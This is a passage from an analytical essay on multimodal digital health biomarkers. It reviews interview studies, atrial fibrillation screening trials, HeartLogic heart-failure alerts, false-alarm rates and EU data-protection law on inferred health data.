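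The signals in a multimodal biomarker are often not independent. Slack and Barclay give the example of a patient who has just come home from hospital with a broken leg, and who walks less, goes out less and sees fewer people, all for the same reason. The three signals together provide little more evidence than one, and a doctor who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

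The patient could explain away all three signals by mentioning the leg, but only if they know that the score depends on movement. This is obvious with a step count. With a combined score for "relapse risk", the patient may not know what to explain, and if the model uses early fusion, the doctor may not know either. Combining signals can therefore make a score harder to contradict even when the extra signals add little evidence.

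Slack and Barclay don't test whether this happens, and the student study included no doctors. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show clinicians a patient who denies being depressed, along with an app's estimate of a 60 percent probability of depression. Half the clinicians would read that the estimate came from one signal, and half that it came from three signals that agreed. The evidence would be equally strong in both versions, so if the second group believed the patient less, the number of signals would be the reason.

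### What 102 people said about computer perception

In the largest interview study, *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (2026), Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues asked 102 people about the problem more directly. "Computer perception" is their term for AI systems that infer mental and behavioural states from sensors, usually several at once. The interviews took place between January and August 2023 and lasted about 45 minutes each. The researchers sorted the concerns into seven themes, and the table shows the percentage of each group that raised each theme at least once.

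| Theme | Everyone (102) | Adolescents (20) | Caregivers (20) | Clinicians (20) | Developers (21) | Scholars of ethics, law and policy (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 86 | 80 | 100 | 85 | 76 | 90 |
| Trustworthiness of the technology | 71 | 40 | 75 | 75 | 81 | 81 |
| Harms to patients | 64 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 43 | 86 |
| Usefulness and implementation | 59 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 71 | 81 |
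| Relevance to the individual patient | 24 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 14 | 38 |
| Regulation and governance | 17 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 19 | 38 |
| Philosophical critiques | 13 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33 |

The biggest gap is over harms, which 18 of the 20 caregivers raised but only 4 of the 20 adolescents did, even though most of the caregivers were the adolescents' parents. The adolescents may worry less about harms, or they may just have said less to the interviewers, since they were below the overall figure on every theme. Privacy may have come up so often partly because it was on the interviewers' list of topics to cover.

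Kostick-Quenet and colleagues consider the importance of context their main new finding. Interviewees pointed out that some people show distress openly while others hide it, and that an algorithm might mistake a hard week at work for a lasting change. The researchers conclude that a step count or a tone of voice is useful only to a clinician who knows what it means for the patient being monitored. Only 24 of the 102 interviewees raised the theme that deals most directly with context, although it also came up under other headings. The paper's emphasis on context is therefore partly the researchers' own interpretation.

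The need for context can be a reason to combine signals. Some interviewees said that heart rate alone can't distinguish stress from exercise, and an accelerometer could help with that. But each added signal also gives someone else more private data, which was the most common worry. Sensors also don't record what an event meant to the person, so someone has to ask them about it at some point.

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues suggest that the danger is greater when software infers a diagnosis or predicts a relapse than when it only shows a pattern, such as hours of sleep, and leaves the interpretation to people. For example, a clinician can look at a sleep chart and ask, "What's keeping you up at night?" This difference in danger fits the earlier finding that most of the ethical concerns come from inference, however many sensors are used.

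Interviews like these are useful for uncovering problems that designers hadn't thought of. Some interviewees feared that patients would share their data only for fear of losing care if they refused. Some clinicians thought that people who expect a device to "speak" for them might get worse at describing their own feelings. The interviews can't show how often either happens. Participants watched a 90-second video explaining the technology before they answered. The adolescents and caregivers came from a study testing such tools, so some may have known them well, but taking part in a study is different from having a doctor who acts on your score. Nine of the 20 adolescents had no diagnosis. Of the 20 clinicians, 14 were also researchers and three were also developers, leaving three who only treated patients.

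The interviews also can't show which dangers are most serious, because the number of people who mention a subject doesn't measure its seriousness. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues believe that the gradual loss of attention to human experience is a far more serious threat than false alarms or breaches of privacy, which they regard as largely solvable. They may be right, but this is their own judgement.

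### Road maps for settling a conflict

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that patients, caregivers and clinicians agree on a "personalized road map" before monitoring starts. It would specify what the system will monitor, when and how the patient will see the results, and which combinations of signals should lead to a call or a change in treatment. It would also set out what to do when the data conflict with the patient's own account. If a watch indicates high stress but the patient feels calm, for instance, the patient and clinician would discuss whether the cause is a fault in the device, something in the patient's circumstances, or a symptom the patient hasn't recognised, without assuming that either the reading or the patient is correct.

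Deciding this in advance is a good idea because a fair procedure is easier to agree on before anyone has a result to defend. It would also force people to ask whether a measure is worth including. A clinic that knew how weakly the Garmin score followed students' own ratings would have little reason to use it to measure how stressed a patient feels, and could avoid many pointless conversations.

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues haven't tested the plan, though. It is harder to write for an early-fusion score than for separate signals, because nobody can list in advance the combinations that will push the score over its threshold. It also leaves open who decides if the conversation ends in disagreement. That may not matter for most patients, since they can refuse the treatment. But someone who faces involuntary treatment can't negotiate on equal terms, and Slack and Barclay's rule against acting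 on the data alone would protect them better.

### Patients and researchers inside biomarker projects

People who have worked with multimodal biomarkers for years often have more practical worries. *Ethical challenges in biomarker research and precision medicine* draws on interviews from 2021 with 28 members of a European consortium that studies eczema and psoriasis, including researchers, company staff and patient representatives. The consortium's multimodal biomarkers combine molecular, genetic and clinical data but use no data from phones or watches, so the study is only indirect evidence about digital biomarkers.

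The study does show that a score can override a patient's experience even when no sensors are involved. One interviewee said that people with mild or moderate eczema felt judged by the severity scales doctors use, because a low grade seemed to deny a lifetime of suffering. Others feared that biomarkers would create "favourite subtypes" of patients, whose disease is easy to treat, and that doctors would dismiss the rest. The researchers called some of what the interviewees described epistemic injustice, a term the interviewees never used themselves.

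Interviewees' concerns depended partly on their jobs. Some of the data analysts thought the only harm in biomarker research was that someone might identify the patients. Researchers who had met patients talked about the strain of trying one failed treatment after another and hoped biomarkers would reduce it. Interviewees who worked with patients also wanted research to give more priority to relieving itch. A developer who talks only to other developers could easily overlook both the strain of failed treatments and the need to relieve itch.

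RADAR-AD is useful here because its participants lived with the technology for weeks. The team used focus groups and a patient advisory board to find out what would bother people, and made the schedule flexible to reduce the burden. To help participants without intruding, staff combined phone calls with remote checks on whether the devices were working. The team also recommends giving participants the kind of feedback an ordinary consumer device provides. In the team's experience, this encourages them to keep going, makes them feel more secure and carries less risk of harm. That seems plausible, since a step count is easier to live with than an unproven estimate of cognitive decline. But the recommendation is based on one project, which had no comparison group that went without feedback. Because RADAR-AD was an observational study, it also provides little evidence of what participants would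 have done if a doctor had believed a score that contradicted them.

### The patient's answer as one more input

Developers could try to avoid the conflict by giving the model the patient's own answers along with the sensor data. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests this may improve the monitoring of cancer symptoms, although most of the evidence so far is exploratory or based on past records.

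For *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) drew up recommendations from the literature and had a panel of experts rate them in two rounds. The first round had 23 participants, and 27 people took part in total. At least 80 percent of the panel agreed with each of 55 recommendations. These include letting patients change their consent over time, checking the model repeatedly after its introduction, involving a wide range of people in the design, and keeping humans in charge of decisions.

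Most of these recommendations are hard to disagree with, which may be why so many of them passed. The panel came mainly from southern Europe, and its agreement shows that the recommendations seem reasonable to specialists. It doesn't show whether they work, or which should take priority when they conflict. For example, monitoring a model for bias may require collecting more personal data than a strict privacy rule would allow.

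Treating what a patient says as one input among many also carries a risk. Suppose a woman having chemotherapy rates her fatigue at 8 out of 10, but she has walked a normal number of steps and slept well. A model that has learned to rely on steps and sleep might give her a low fatigue score, even though her answer was in the data. She might have walked that far only because she had children to take to school. Her doctor could easily miss this if the screen showed only the final score. Showing her answer next to the score would take almost no extra work, and for a symptom like fatigue, which only she can feel, her answer should normally take priority.

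## Trials and products in use: what happens when people act on the scores

A patient with fatigue can tell her doctor that a low fatigue score is wrong, but someone with an irregular heartbeat they can't feel has no experience to compare with the result. The only way to learn whether acting on such a result helps is to track outcomes in large groups of people, which researchers have done repeatedly for atrial fibrillation.

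In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers beat irregularly and blood clots can form there. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Blood thinners lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. Episodes are often short and unnoticed, and *Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening* (Langén, Winstén and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stroke is the first sign of the condition in roughly one patient in four. A device that detected the condition earlier might prevent these strokes, and it needs only one kind of data, heart rhythm.

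### Screening with one signal

The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. Their watches checked their pulse with an optical sensor for a median of 117 days. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 2,161 people, or 0.52 percent, received a notification of an irregular pulse. The researchers mailed ECG patches for people to wear for up to a week, and 450 people returned one with usable data. Of those, 34 percent had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. When the watch flagged an irregular pulse during that time, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84 percent of the time.

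The 34 and 84 percent figures are compatible because atrial fibrillation comes and goes. A person could have had it on the day of the first notification but not during the week with the patch. The 84 percent comes from people whose watch flagged them again that week, and they probably had more frequent episodes than the rest. Neither figure covers the four-fifths of notified people who didn't return a usable patch.

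The study also had no comparison group, so it could test whether the watch was accurate but not whether notifying people helped them (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025, *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*).

The Danish LOOP trial, which reported in 2021, could test that. It included 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one risk factor for stroke. A quarter, chosen at random, received a small implanted recorder that monitored their heart rhythm continuously. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32 percent of this group and about 12 percent of the others. *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that the use of blood thinners also roughly tripled. But the monitored group did not have significantly fewer strokes or deaths. A later analysis, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in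 Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes either.

Green and colleagues interpret LOOP as suggesting that the benefits of continuous monitoring are probably "a costly mirage". That goes further than the trial's result, because a trial can fail to show a reduction that exists. Langén and colleagues pooled seven screening trials with 76,458 participants and found 7 percent fewer strokes and related clots among people assigned to screening. When they left LOOP out, the reduction shrank to 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant, so LOOP's own result must have been in the direction of a benefit.

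A 7 percent reduction in strokes is a small effect on a common event. If 100 of 1,000 people aged 75 would have a stroke in the next ten years, screening would reduce that to about 93. Langén and colleagues estimate that doctors would have to screen 148 people to prevent one stroke, with a plausible range of 79 to 2,501. They found no effect on major bleeding or deaths.

Treating atrial fibrillation may not have caused even this reduction. Two large Swedish trials, STROKESTOP and STROKESTOP II, dominate the pooled result, and in both, the screened and unscreened groups used blood thinners at similar rates. An invitation to screening may have prompted some people to see a doctor about their blood pressure, while the unscreened group never heard about the study. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) reports that only 51 percent of the people invited to the first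 trial took part. In *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults*, Mansour, Hussein and Foda (2026) reviewed trials in people aged 65 and over and judged them too different to pool.

Two newer trials again found more atrial fibrillation. In AMALFI, British patients received an ECG patch by post (European Society of Cardiology, 2025). EQUAL was a Dutch trial of the Apple Watch (*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, 2026).

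| Trial | Participants | Monitoring | Diagnosed, screened and usual care | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP (2021) | 6,004 | Implanted recorder, for years | 32% and about 12% | No significant reduction |
| AMALFI (2025) | 5,040 | Patch for 14 days | 6.8% and 5.4% | 2.7% and 2.5% |
| EQUAL (2026) | 437 | Watch for six months | 9.6% and 2.3% | Too few people to tell |

The difference in strokes in AMALFI could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The percentages in EQUAL correspond to 21 people in the watch group and 5 in the other group. More than half of the 21 had no symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes Heartline, a much larger trial designed to study clinical outcomes as well as diagnoses in more than 34,000 older adults using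 an Apple Watch program.

### Why more diagnoses prevented few strokes

A very sensitive device may mostly add mild cases. People diagnosed by LOOP's recorders spent a median of 0.13 percent of the time in atrial fibrillation, or about two minutes a day. In AMALFI, 55 percent of the patients diagnosed by the patch had atrial fibrillation for less than a tenth of the recording, although 33 percent had it throughout. The evidence for blood thinners came from patients diagnosed in ordinary care, often because of symptoms, and may not apply to someone who has atrial fibrillation for two minutes a day.

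Another reason is that atrial fibrillation causes only some strokes. Relatively few of the strokes in LOOP came from clots formed in the heart. Even a perfect heart monitor and a perfect drug would not have prevented most of the others.

An analysis presented in April 2026 found that among patients whose pacemakers had detected atrial fibrillation, those who spent more time in it did not have more strokes, as Cardiac Rhythm News reported in *AI-driven analysis finds no link between AF burden and stroke risk* (2026). The finding may not apply to people who are in atrial fibrillation all the time, but it suggests that the length of an episode is a poor guide to who needs treatment. This weakens the case for software that ignores short episodes and reports only long ones.

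Experts still disagree about whether to screen for atrial fibrillation. European guidelines recommend considering screening for everyone aged 75 and over, and from 65 for people with other risk factors. According to *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Electronic Health Records*, the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening because it sees no compelling evidence that screening improves health. A British trial called SAFER has enrolled 82,000 people and should report on strokes in 2027. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* warns that even this trial may be too small to settle the question unless its results are pooled with those of other trials.

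After trials with tens of thousands of participants, doctors still can't be sure that looking for atrial fibrillation in people who feel well does much good, even though it is a recognised disease, an ECG can confirm it, and an effective drug exists. None of this uncertainty comes from combining signals. A developer who wants people to act on a combined dementia score has much more to prove.

### Heart-failure alerts from five kinds of signal

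Heart failure is a more promising condition for a combined score. As it worsens, fluid builds up in the lungs, and the patient may struggle to breathe and need hospital care. Doctors can often reduce the fluid with diuretics, drugs that make the body pass more water, so a few weeks' warning could be useful.

Some patients already have an implanted defibrillator or a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's chambers. In newer devices from Boston Scientific, an algorithm called HeartLogic combines several signals into one index. *Remote Management of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Devices* gives the physiological reason for including each signal.

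| Signal | What happens as heart failure worsens |
|---|---|
| Heart sounds | The first sound weakens as the heart contracts less strongly, and a third sound grows louder |
| Breathing | Breaths become fast and shallow |
| Chest impedance (resistance to a small electric current) | It falls, because fluid conducts better than air |
| Heart rate at night | It tends to rise |
| Physical activity | It falls as the patient tires |

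Every day the device measures how far these signals have worsened from the patient's recent baseline. A proprietary formula turns the changes into an index from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold for an alert is 16. The alert then stays on until the index drops below a lower value, normally 6. As *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* shows, doctors can see a graph of each signal as well as the index. If a patient stopped walking because of a broken leg, for example, they could see that activity had fallen but heart sounds and breathing were normal.

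The MultiSENSE study developed the algorithm on one group of patients and tested it on another group of 443. The algorithm gave an alert before 70 percent of heart-failure events, defined as hospital admissions or visits for intravenous treatment. The median warning was 34 days, according to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*. The algorithm also gave 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient per year.

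For 100 patients, that would mean 147 unexplained alerts in a year. If those patients had 20 heart-failure events, a figure invented for this example, the algorithm would warn of 14, so only about 9 percent of all alerts would precede an event. That may be acceptable if most of the other alerts lead only to a phone call, but less so if doctors respond to each one by raising the diuretic dose, which can dehydrate patients and strain their kidneys.

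A later study of 104 patients reported only 0.37 unexplained alerts per patient per year and classed 60 percent of alerts as clinically meaningful. However, the study counted an alert as meaningful if it came before symptoms or a hospital admission, or if doctors acted on it. A false alarm would therefore count as meaningful if a doctor changed the treatment because of it.

### One heart-failure signal against several

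Combining signals seems to improve the prediction. *Artificial intelligence and digital health for volume maintenance in hemodialysis patients* compares HeartLogic's sensitivity of 70 percent with 21.6 percent for chest impedance alone. But those figures come from different trials with different patients, and sensitivity means little without the number of false alarms, since a device that gave an alert every day would never miss an event.

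PARTNERS HF is a better comparison because it tested both approaches in one study. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* reports that patients flagged by a combination of signals had 5.5 times the risk of a heart-failure event in the next month that unflagged patients had. For patients flagged by chest impedance alone, the ratio was 2.7. The combination included heart rate, activity and rhythm disturbances but no heart sounds, so it wasn't HeartLogic. Part of its advantage may also come from stricter criteria that flagged fewer, sicker people. The study is still fairly good evidence that extra signals can help when researchers know why each one should change.

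Whether the alerts improve patients' lives is a separate question. In MANAGE-HF, doctors received HeartLogic alerts for 200 patients and most often responded by adjusting diuretics. *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that after a year, the patients' median level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, had fallen from 1,316 to 743 picograms per millilitre.

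That is encouraging, but the trial compared the same patients before and after. To join, they must have been in hospital within the past year or needed an unscheduled visit within the past 90 days, and people who enrol soon after their condition worsens tend to improve anyway. NT-proBNP is also a biomarker, not an outcome that patients feel, so this result has the same weakness as the suppressed heartbeats in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. MultiSENSE wasn't randomised either, and it measured how well the alerts predicted events, not whether acting on them prevented any.

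bishnusubedi's *ACC 2026* (2026), a blogger's summary of a cardiology conference, gives a more direct result for a single signal. It describes a trial in which doctors managed patients' fluid using lung impedance measured from outside the body. These patients had significantly fewer deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure. The blog is a weak source and gives no figures. The trial also covered a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. But if the result holds, doctors can help some patients with one well-chosen signal, even though several signals might predict better.

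HeartLogic is close to the best case for a multimodal score. The physiology behind its inputs is known, the doctor can inspect them, and there is a treatment to adjust. The patients already know they are ill and have the implant, so the alert doesn't turn a healthy person into a patient. These advantages come from the disease and the product's design, and a five-sensor score without these advantages would be much harder to defend.

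### False alarms from one condition and from 188

In the hypothetical example of a blood test for amyloid, half the positive results were correct. The share is much lower for a rarer condition. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of people who have a condition and clears 90 percent of people who don't, and 2 percent of the population has it. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the condition, and the test finds 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 positive results, or 14 percent, are correct.

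More signals could reduce this problem. If they helped the test clear 95 percent of healthy people, it would wrongly flag 49 people, and 25 percent of its alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms would also rise if doctors used the test only on people at higher risk, which is why screening trials for atrial fibrillation recruit older people.

A tool that covers many conditions has a problem that better sensors may not fix. The sleep model SleepFM-2 ranked patients fairly well for 188 conditions. Suppose a company turned it into an alert system, and each of the 188 alerts correctly cleared 95 percent of the people without that condition. A person with none of them would get, on average:

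188 × 0.05 = 9.4 false alarms

SleepFM-2's scores tend to rise and fall together, which would concentrate the alarms in fewer people but leave the average unchanged.

This problem arises because the model screens for many conditions, not because it uses many kinds of data. A model that screened for 188 conditions with the same accuracy using only step counts would also produce an average of 9.4 false alarms. HeartLogic uses five kinds of signal but has only one kind of alert. To bring the average below one across the 188 conditions, the company would need each alert to correctly rule out its condition in about 99.5 percent of people who don't have it, and stricter thresholds usually miss more people who do.

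In the P100 study, a test of "scientific wellness" that Green and colleagues describe, researchers collected billions of data points from 108 people without symptoms and gave them health coaching. Every participant had a risk factor or an early condition such as prediabetes. The researchers reported that risk factors improved, but without a control group they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

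### Worry, visits and follow-up tests

The burden an alarm creates depends on what people do next. Green and colleagues interviewed 43 Danish general practitioners between 2020 and 2025 for two projects on health data. One GP described patients who came in after their watches warned of atrial fibrillation. The GP recorded an ECG in the clinic, found nothing and sent them to a cardiologist, who monitored them for several more days. Another GP called the watches "unauthorized screening", because patients arrived with a possible diagnosis that no doctor had decided to look for.

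Some of the doctors found watch data useful for patients with symptoms, because it can show what the heart was doing when someone felt a flutter. They were more sceptical about its value for people who felt well. One said that self-monitoring mostly created new worries and sometimes distracted from a more important problem. But doctors have a partial view of this, because they meet the people whose watch alarmed them, and anyone reassured by a normal reading has no reason to book an appointment.

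*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports on 86 people in MIPACT, a US study whose participants used an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure cuff. All 86 had contacted the researchers about an irregular heartbeat, and five turned out to have atrial fibrillation. In a survey, 26 of the 76 people whom the researchers could assess reported mild anxiety about the notifications and 6 reported moderate anxiety, so about six times as many people were anxious as had the condition. But nearly all the notifications came from the cuff, and people who weren't worried may have been less likely to get in touch.

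The EQUAL trial provides a better comparison because it assigned people to the watch at random. According to the American College of Cardiology, 5.9 percent of the watch group had emergency visits, compared with 8.3 percent of the control group. The difference is about five people and could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the fear that watches send more patients to hospital. Unlike ordinary buyers, these patients had a team review their ECGs within 24 hours, so they didn't have to interpret a worrying reading alone.

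Expert review is needed because a watch often can't classify its own recording. In another 2026 trial, patients used an Apple Watch to check their heart rhythm after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) reports that the watch left a third of the recordings unclassified, but was right about 95 percent of the time when it labelled one as atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm. The watch group was also more likely to have a recurrence detected. Those patients had a known condition and a clinic waiting for their results, which makes an unclear recording easier to deal with.

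Even if few users get an alarm, they could need a huge amount of follow-up. Stanford Medicine (2019) presented the Apple Heart Study's notification rate of 0.52 percent as reassuring. But about half a billion watches have suitable sensors, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*. At the same rate, 2.6 million of their users would be notified within about four months. Giving each of them an ECG patch for a week would produce about 18 million days of recordings, which health services would have to pay someone to read.

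Green and colleagues object that companies sell the monitoring first and leave others to find out later whether it helps. They call this a "temporal disruption of evidence". Van de Poel proposes almost the reverse, which is to introduce an experimental technology slowly and stop if it does harm. A company could follow his advice by switching on a new alert for a random tenth of its users and comparing their diagnoses, treatments and hospital visits with everyone else's, provided they had agreed to take part.

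### Readiness scores and chat assistants

Many watches and rings give a daily "readiness" or "recovery" score. It typically combines heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, sleep and recent activity into a number meant to indicate how much strain the body can take that day. Like HeartLogic, it uses several signals and compares them with the wearer's own baseline. Researchers can check HeartLogic alerts against hospital admissions, but no comparable event would show that a readiness score of 62 should have been 75.

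The scores usually lead to mild advice, such as resting or going for a shorter run, so a wrong score does little harm on any one day. The harm could build up if people stop trusting how they feel. One of the Danish doctors described patients who came in because their watch showed they were sleeping badly, which they hadn't noticed themselves. Garmin's combined stress score barely matched students' own ratings of stress, so someone who feels calm has little reason to see a doctor about a high score.

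Companies could test these scores fairly cheaply by hiding them from a random half of willing users for two months and then comparing the two groups' sleep, exercise, injuries and anxiety. If the people who saw their scores did no better, users might still enjoy the scores, but it would be hard to justify collecting a year of heart and sleep data to produce them.

A more basic problem is that chat assistants that read linked watch data and medical records can give inconsistent answers. A user who asks for a heart health grade, for example, can get a confident answer with reasons. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same records could get a B on Monday and a D on Tuesday. At least one of those grades would be wrong, and a user with no medical knowledge could discover this by asking twice.

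A developer could run the same check properly by submitting the records of 100 people ten times each, with small changes in the wording of the question, and counting how often the grade changed. A fixed formula such as HeartLogic's passes automatically, because the same inputs always give the same index. An assistant that fails is too unreliable to guide treatment, however many kinds of data it uses. Passing doesn't show that its grades are accurate, because an assistant that gave everyone a B would also pass.

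Chat assistants also have no fixed list of conditions. Somebody could measure an error rate for each condition in the 188-condition tool, but a user can ask an assistant about anything in their records. Developers could limit the damage by using tested software to calculate any score and the assistant only to explain it. The assistant could also ask whether the person has any symptoms, has just changed medication or has a broken leg before suggesting that anything is wrong, which a watch can't easily do.

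## The law on health information inferred from other data

People can keep their medical records private and still reveal much about their health. In the step-count experiment, a model recognised diabetes fairly well from a week of step counts, which most people wouldn't consider medical information. Privacy law developed largely around records, with rules about who holds them, who may see them and how patients correct mistakes. Those rules fit inferred scores poorly, because the person never supplied the score and may not know it exists.

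### Weak rights over inferences in Europe

The best-known legal analysis of this problem is Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They concluded that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. The GDPR lets people get a copy of their data, have it corrected or deleted, move it elsewhere or object to its use. These rights are all weaker for data that a company inferred, often because the company can weigh its trade secrets against the person's request.

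A user can correct a wrong date of birth by sending in a copy of their passport, but a user with a score of 0.37 for cognitive decline has no document to prove that it should have been 0.25. Wachter and Mittelstadt trace part of the problem to earlier rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Court used data protection law to check the data going into a decision, but left people to find another law if they wanted to dispute the resulting evaluation.

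Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences". Before using a high-risk inference widely, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. The three questions that Haltaufderheide and colleagues want researchers to answer closely follow this list.

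The article is less clear about which inferences would count as high-risk. In most places, an inference has to meet only one of two conditions: it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or it is hard to verify but used for important decisions. In one passage, it has to meet both. The right would cover a dementia score that an app shows only to its user under the first definition, because the score is so private, but probably not under the second, because nobody has used the score to make an important decision.

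Under the reliability requirement, a company selling a stress score would struggle to justify it if the model did little better than chance on students from a different year, as happened in the Korean study. But a company that writes its own justification will usually conclude that its inferences are reasonable, so a regulator would need the staff and legal power to challenge that conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that lawmakers would have to balance the new right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

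They identify another gap that matters for foundation models. A company can build a model from anonymous data or from other people's data, and the person it later assesses has no rights over that data. For example, someone whose wristband movement data is analysed by a model trained on strangers' brain-wave recordings can ask about their own score but not about those recordings.

### Rulings on what counts as health data

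The GDPR prohibits using health data and a few other sensitive categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2019 lawyers still disagreed about when ordinary data fell into these categories. Some thought it depended on whether the company intended to infer something sensitive. By their reasoning, the order book of a pizzeria that delivers to a drug treatment centre would not be health data unless the owner meant to learn about the customers' health. Others also required the inference to be reliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued against both conditions, because a company can treat someone badly based on a wrong guess.

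The Court has since rejected both conditions. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law under which certain officials' declarations of interests were published online (case C-184/20). The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court decided that data that indirectly reveal something sensitive get the same protection as data that state it openly. It also noted that publishing several such facts together makes the intrusion worse, because readers can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's private life.

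The ruling most relevant to health scores is the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), about a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and the medicine they wanted. The Court classed the orders as health data, even though some of the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. An order qualified if someone could learn about a person's health from it through "collation or deduction", regardless of whether the conclusion was correct or the seller was trying to reach it.

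"Collation" means bringing pieces of information together, so the number of signals can matter legally. Under the Court's test, combining the typing and bedtime records from the earlier example could turn two ordinary datasets into health data. A single stream can also meet the test, as the step counts show.

Read literally, the test might cover every step counter. Wachter and Mittelstadt had warned that almost any data can become sensitive once someone can draw inferences from it, and they thought this made the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data unsound. The pharmacy ruling leaves open how strong the link to health must be, and an order for a particular medicine is much better evidence of someone's health than a typing rhythm. But a company that calculates a named user's dementia risk could hardly deny that it is handling health data. It then can't rely on its own "legitimate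 interests", the legal ground that companies often use for ordinary data, and will usually need explicit consent.

### Rights to see and challenge a score

In 2025 Haltaufderheide and colleagues repeated the older criticism that inferred data "often fall outside existing rights of access, correction, or contestation". The Lithuanian and pharmacy rulings don't settle whether this is still true, because they decide what counts as sensitive data and leave open what a person can do about a score.

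Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice on credit scores are more relevant. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

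The criticism now seems too strong about access, because a score that a company stores under someone's name is personal data, and the person can ask to see it. An explanation may be harder to provide. A company could clearly explain the typing and bedtime score ("your risk would be 10 percent if your bedtime had also changed"), but it could not do so for many opaque scores, whether they use several sensors or a single ECG.

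The criticism is stronger for correction and challenge. The GDPR's right to contest a decision applies only if a machine made the decision alone and the effects are legal or similarly serious. A doctor who reads the score and then orders a brain scan has normally made the decision herself. An alert on a phone may not count as a decision at all, even if it distresses the user for weeks.

People also need to know that a score exists before they can ask for it. The pharmacy ruling may help, because the Court allowed EU countries to let a company's competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. A competitor is more likely than a customer to notice that an app is estimating its users' health without telling them.

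### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" someone's health, beliefs or sexual orientation, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. This would have removed much of the protection for inferences. A pattern of clinic visits would no longer have counted as sensitive data, and a dementia risk inferred from typing is even less direct.

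The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which would keep the current definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that their position would also make it easier to train AI, by letting companies use personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, with a right for people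 to object.

A further exception would cover sensitive data used in developing and operating AI. The Commission's version would apply only if a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway, according to a note from the Council of the EU. The member states have added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

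This exception could matter a great deal for foundation models. A company building a dementia detector wouldn't qualify, because it plainly aims to process health data. But a company that trains a general model of human movement might say it has no such aim, then add a small dementia model two years later. That second step would still need its own legal basis, but most of the development would already be done. The Court treated the company's aim as irrelevant in the pharmacy case, and the exception would make it relevant again.

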